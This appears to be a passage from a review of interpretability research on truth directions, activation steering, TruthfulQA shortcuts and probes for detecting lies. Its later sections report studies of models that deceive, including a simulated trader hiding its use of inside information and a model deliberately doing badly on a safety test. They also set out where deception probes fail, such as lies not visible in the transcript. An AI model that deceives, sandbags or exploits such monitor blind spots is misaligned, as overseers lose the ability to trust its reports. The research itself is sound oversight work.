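Evans and colleagues also distinguish between the background knowledge and the "truthful orientation" that a model needs to do well on TruthfulQA. In 2021 the largest models often did worst, but by 2025 the most capable models tended to score highest. If training has already given all of them a similar orientation, the remaining differences in score mostly reflect knowledge. Steering was supposed to improve the orientation, so there may be less for it to fix in a recent chat model than there was in LLaMA-7B.

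#### Telling true from false without the question

The new version also has shortcuts. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters on half of the pairs to choose between the two answers without seeing the question, and it chose correctly on 83% of the rest. The model may have judged some answers by their content rather than their style. For example, "Nothing happens if you eat watermelon seeds" is a complete claim, and a model that knows about digestion can judge it without the question.

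Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, avoid this ambiguity by using a classifier with no knowledge at all. It receives just six numbers about an answer:

- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges
- how many words it has
- how long the words are on average
- how varied the words are

A logistic regression on features that include the number of negations distinguished true from false answers in the new version with 68.9% accuracy. The number of negations mattered most, and without it accuracy fell to 62.5%. Namjoo and colleagues report that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

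Negation is a natural way to reject a misconception, so the pattern isn't simply a mistake in the benchmark, but it still matters for steering. ITI's directions run from the average false answer to the average true one, so they will include some tendency towards "no" and hedging as well as whatever represents truth. The best probe on a single attention head in the original experiments was 83.3% accurate. If style alone gives nearly 69%, it could account for more than half of that probe's lead over guessing. This comparison is rough because the Harvard group used every reference answer, while the audit used one pair per question. A direction that makes the model more likely to reject a question's premise would raise scores on a benchmark where most premises are false, but could do harm where the premise is true.

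Namjoo and colleagues therefore removed the pairs that most strengthened the pattern. Their program scores each pair by how closely its differences in the six features match those of the whole dataset, removes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier and repeats. It then restores any pair it can without exceeding the target. This leaves 476 of 790 pairs, on which the classifier is 52.2% accurate. Fourteen models rank in much the same order on the smaller set as on the full one, with a rank correlation of 0.915.

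They also had a language model generate 131 test questions in which the style is reversed, so that the false answer has the negation, hedging or extra length and the true one is a plain assertion. They checked these questions by hand. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on the full benchmark got only 26.7% of them right, which means it had mostly learned the style. Training on the cleaned pairs raised this to 45.0%, so some of the style remained. Five of the nine kinds of classifier improved significantly.

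One could test steering directly with the same materials by computing ITI's directions from the 476 cleaned pairs, comparing them with the original ones, and seeing how the steered models answer the 131 reversed questions. A direction for truth should improve answers to both the ordinary TruthfulQA questions and the reversed ones. If the original directions mostly encode a tendency to deny and hedge, they should improve answers to the ordinary questions and worsen answers to the reversed ones.

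## How far the datasets, the mean-difference recipe and the probes spread

Researchers who modified inference-time intervention (ITI) were still trying to make models' answers more truthful. Hoscilowicz and colleagues, for example, used a nonlinear probe, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues made the intervention's strength adjustable. Other groups used parts of the 2023 work for other purposes. Some ran new methods on Marks and Tegmark's statements, and some used differences between average activations to change traits that have little to do with truth. The most ambitious use is lie detection, where a probe has to recognise that a model is asserting something it represents as false.

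### Publication and influence

NeurIPS 2023, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, accepted the ITI paper by Li and colleagues as a spotlight in its main track. Marks and Tegmark presented a first version of their work that year at a NeurIPS workshop on tracing the causes of model behaviour. Their revised paper appeared in 2024 at the first Conference on Language Modeling (COLM).

In its March 2026 edition, Paper Digest, a private service that ranks research papers, placed Li and colleagues' paper 15th among the more than 3,000 accepted at NeurIPS 2023. The paper is clearly well known, but its rank doesn't show how many people used the method. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey, cites ITI in its introduction as an example of steering a model by editing its activations. Researchers can cite ITI for this general idea without having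 run it or believing that it makes models honest.

Marks and Tegmark put their code and datasets online. Kenneth Li released "honest" LLaMA and LLaMA-2 models, so anyone can try ITI without writing code for the intervention. Bau Lab, an interpretability group at Northeastern University, explains ITI to newcomers on a page about steering.

### New studies on the same statements

The true/false datasets have probably had more direct reuse than either group's complete method. A file of short labelled sentences works with any model, whereas a direction computed for LLaMA-13B is meaningless in a model with different weights. Bürger and colleagues used the statements to study negation, and Makou and colleagues used them to repeat the causal experiment. For *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis and colleagues built six factual tasks on the sets of plain, negated and "and" sentences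 about cities, and ran them on four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Research on the geometry of truth directions continued into July 2026, when Vicidomini published the study of small models.

Shared data make results easier to compare but less independent. If sentences about large cities have some quirk that makes truth easy to detect, it will affect every study that uses them. Agreement between five studies that use the cities set is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between five studies with separately written sentences.

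#### Probing what a component does

In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026), Walker, Humayun and colleagues from Rice University, Google Research and Brown University used the datasets to test a different idea about where to look for features. They probe a vector that summarises how a component of the network would respond to small changes in its input, whereas an ordinary probe reads an activation.

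Let f be the component and z its input. The Jacobian J is the matrix whose entry Jᵢⱼ says how fast output i changes as input j changes. The centroid of z adds up these rates over all the outputs:

c(z) = Jᵀ1, so cⱼ = Σᵢ ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ

Here 1 is a vector of ones. (The name "centroid" comes from a geometric description of how networks divide up their input space, not from the average of a class.) Suppose a component has two inputs and two outputs, max(0, z₁ − z₂) and max(0, z₁ + z₂). At z = (2, 1) both outputs are positive. The first changes at rates 1 and −1 and the second at rates 1 and 1, so the centroid is their sum, (2, 0). It is also (2, 0) at z = (4, 1), where the component applies the same rule. At z = (1, 2) the first output stays at zero under small changes in z, so the centroid is (1, 1). The centroid therefore depends on which rule the component is applying, and is the same for all inputs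 under that rule. In a transformer the rules blend smoothly into one another, but the same calculation gives the centroid.

A probe can read information the model never uses, and this old problem motivates the work. Walker and colleagues prove that if a network built from units like the ones above treats two groups of inputs as distinct features, some layer must separate the groups linearly. But linear separation in one layer doesn't show that the network treats the groups as distinct, because a later layer may discard the difference, for instance if its weights are zero. A probe on the earlier layer would still find the difference.

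They demonstrated the problem by training a network to name garments in pictures, each tinted with one of ten colours. In some versions the colour was a clue to the garment, and in others it was random. Linear probes on the activations could read the colour even when it was random, while probes on the centroids could read it only to the extent that it helped with the task.

In their language-model test, Walker and colleagues computed two mass-mean probes at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, one from activations and one from the centroids of the layer's multilayer perceptron. They built both probes from only the "likely" set, whose texts end in a probable or an improbable token and have no true/false labels, and then applied the probes to Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements. The centroid probe transferred better, and extracting centroids takes only about 10 to 15% longer than extracting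 activations.

Walker and colleagues overstate this result when they say it confirms that centroids capture the action of outputting a truthful statement. Marks and Tegmark had used the "likely" set only as a control for probability. A probe for probability may do better on truth with centroids because they hold a cleaner signal of what the model will treat as true, or because they mix truth and probability together more than activations do. The most relevant results are those on the negated statements, where truth and probability are opposed. A more direct test would be to compute both probes from the cities statements and their negations, then compare how well they transfer to other subjects.

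### The mean difference as a general recipe

In 2023, several groups arrived at similar methods of steering along a difference between averages, from different starting points. Later uses therefore can't all be traced back to the Harvard group.

Alex Turner, who later found the shortcuts in TruthfulQA, introduced activation addition with Thiergart and other colleagues. The method computes a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", by subtracting the activation for the second prompt from the activation for the first. An early account appeared on a forum in May 2023, a month before the ITI paper. Turner's group credits a 2022 paper by Subramani and colleagues for the idea of a steering vector, so neither Turner's group nor the ITI group was the first to add one to a model's activations.

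In their forum post on the Harvard work, Li and colleagues describe ITI as an interventional application of contrast-consistent search, the unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues. They also mention Othello-GPT, a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. In 2022, Li and others had edited that model's activations so that it chose moves as if the pieces were arranged differently.

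Andy Zou and colleagues published *Representation Engineering* in October 2023, the same month as Marks and Tegmark's first paper. Its abstract lists honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking among the problems the approach can help with. Zou and colleagues mostly used the main direction of variation among the differences between paired prompts, which is not necessarily the same as the average difference.

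Contrastive activation addition, which Nina Rimsky and colleagues described in December 2023 in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, is closer to ITI's formula. Turner was one of the co-authors. The researchers wrote many multiple-choice questions about a behaviour such as sycophancy, meaning telling users what they want to hear. Each question gives a pair of texts, one ending in the answer that shows the behaviour and one in the answer that doesn't. If aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the two activations at the answer, the steering vector is

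(1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻) = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so this is a mass-mean direction for sycophancy. The pairing helps because both texts contain the same question, so its subject contributes equally to μ⁺ and μ⁻ and mostly cancels. Rimsky and colleagues add the vector to the residual stream at every token after the user's prompt. Unlike ITI, this doesn't require choosing attention heads. On Llama 2 chat models, the method changed several behaviours, including refusals and made-up answers, and it still had an effect when the models already had a system prompt or fine-tuning for the same behaviour.

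This method probably grew out of activation addition, using many pairs instead of one, and arrived at the formula that ITI already used. The truth research mainly added a reason to trust that formula. Marks and Tegmark's experiments, and the mathematical argument that EleutherAI wrote in response, explain why the difference in means should steer better than the weights of a trained classifier.

#### From single behaviours to personas

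In *Persona Vectors* (2025), a group working with Anthropic automated the mean-difference recipe. Owain Evans, one of the creators of TruthfulQA, is a co-author. A language model takes a written description of a trait, such as "evil", sycophancy or a tendency to make things up, and generates opposing system prompts and a set of questions. The researchers then collect replies that show the trait and replies that don't, average the activations over each reply, and take the difference between the two groups' averages.

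Besides steering finished models, the researchers used the vectors in training. Fine-tuning on flawed data can make a model more sycophantic or malicious as a side effect. They found that adding the unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning limits this. Because the vector already supplies the shift, the weights need to move less in that direction, and the vector is absent when people use the model. This also harmed the model's general abilities less than subtracting the vector afterwards. Li and colleagues had measured this kind of harm for ITI on ordinary web text.

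### What the two groups did next

The Harvard group's most direct sequel concerns toxicity. Developers usually filter toxic text out of training data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Kenneth Li, Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg asked whether developers should keep some of it, so that the model learns a clear direction for toxicity that they can later subtract. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on clean web text mixed with varying proportions of posts from the forum 4chan.

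Adding more toxic data to the training set made the models more toxic without ITI, but it also made their internal representation of toxicity less entangled with other features. With ITI, these models had a better trade-off between low toxicity and general ability than models trained on clean text.

The reason may be geometric. Suppose the directions for toxicity and for some useful feature both have length 1, and the cosine between them is c. Subtracting s units of toxicity then also changes the useful feature by s × c. With s = 4, the useful feature moves by 2 units if c = 0.5, but by only 0.4 if c = 0.1. A model trained on little toxic text is under less pressure to give toxicity its own direction, so c may be larger. If the same argument applies to truth, a model trained on a fair number of recognisable falsehoods should be easier to steer towards true answers. Ravfogel and colleagues'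 results with small transformers are loosely consistent with this, since the ones with trainable attention formed no linear truth signal when their training text contained no falsehoods. Results from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on forum posts can't show whether the prediction holds for steering a large model.

Members of the group also turned from what a model represents about the world to what it represents about its user. Li, Patel, Viégas and Wattenberg co-wrote *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) with other researchers. The team trained linear probes to read a chat model's assumptions about the user's age, gender, education and social class, displayed the results beside the conversation, and let users change those assumptions by steering the model. Like ITI, the system combines probes with shifts in the model's activations, but the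 user decides when to apply the shifts.

In his Harvard doctoral dissertation, *Mechanistic Control of Language Models*, Li (2025) argues that a partial understanding of how language models work already provides useful ways to control them, though he concedes that a full understanding is far off. ITI illustrates both points, since it changes answers substantially even though nobody is sure what its directions represent.

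Marks moved to Anthropic, where he leads a team called Cognitive Oversight, according to MATS's *Samuel Marks*. The team wants to oversee AI systems by checking the processes behind their behaviour for anything suspicious, rather than by judging whether the behaviour looks good. It lists lie detection among its research problems. It studies both methods that read a model's internals, such as probes, and methods that only question the model.

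### From false statements to lies

A lie detector needs more than a truth direction. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia because it learned that in training is wrong but isn't lying. A model that writes a story or follows an instruction to state something false will produce sentences it represents as untrue without deceiving anyone. Marks and Tegmark left deception out of their 2023 study.

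Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained probes to detect deception itself. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (February 2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and two small training sets. In one, the model received contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, a design taken from *Representation Engineering*. The other consisted of replies in simple role-play scenarios. The researchers tested the probes on more realistic deception, including a simulated trader that conceals its use of inside information and a model that deliberately does badly on a safety test.

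The probe's AUROC on these tests was between 0.96 and 0.999. When the cut-off was set so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary, unrelated chat replies, it flagged 95 to 99% of the deceptive replies. The probe did well at this transfer, which is much harder than the transfer from cities to Spanish words, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged its performance insufficient for a robust defence.

When deception is rare, most of the replies the probe flags can be false alarms. Suppose, using an invented rate, that a model writes a million replies and 100 are deceptive. The probe would catch about 97 of those but also flag 1% of the honest replies, or about 10,000, so only about one flagged reply in a hundred would be deceptive. The flags could still be useful if each one then got a slower, more careful check, but they wouldn't be reliable enough to act on alone.

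Like the 2023 papers, this study uses a linear probe in the hope that a direction found in simple data will work on complicated data. Its training labels differ in that they record whether the model is being honest in its situation, so the direction could represent an intention to deceive, a deceptive role, or a mismatch between what the model says and what it represents as true.

#### Harder tests

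A detector can do well on a few scenarios and fail on kinds of lie those scenarios don't cover. *Liars' Bench* (November 2025), by Kieron Kretschmar, Walter Laurito, Sharan Maiya and Marks, was built to expose such failures. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models. The lies differ in the model's reason for lying and in what the lie is about.

The researchers tested three detection techniques, including some that read activations, and found that all of them systematically missed certain kinds of lies. They did especially poorly when the transcript alone didn't reveal that the model had lied. Probes would be most useful in those cases, since a person or another language model can check the rest by reading.

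The range of topics the lies cover matters particularly for truth directions. A direction found with statements about cities may well work for other facts about the world. There is much less reason to expect it to work when a model misreports something about itself, such as an instruction it has received or what it intends to do, because the training statements contain nothing of that sort and the model may represent it quite differently.

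Also in November 2025, Anthropic published *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, with Marks again among the authors. Rowan Wang and colleagues assembled models that lie in a range of settings and compared ways of making them honest and of catching their lies. Fine-tuning on general examples of not deceiving and prompts that encourage honesty improved honesty the most, and neither technique requires a truth direction. Similarly, in the Harvard group's first comparison, a prompt with a few good examples raised LLaMA-7B's score more than ITI did.

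#### Probes in a deployed model

Probes have reached at least one frontier model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026), Google DeepMind reports that its research informed the deployment of activation probes in public versions of Gemini. These probes look for attempts to misuse the model, such as requests for help with cyberattacks, rather than judging whether its answers are true.

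The main difficulty was that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens had seen a smaller version of this problem when their truth probes failed on false sentences followed by a few lines of small talk. Google DeepMind addressed the length problem by changing how the probe combines information from many tokens. A truth probe for long conversations would probably need a similar change.
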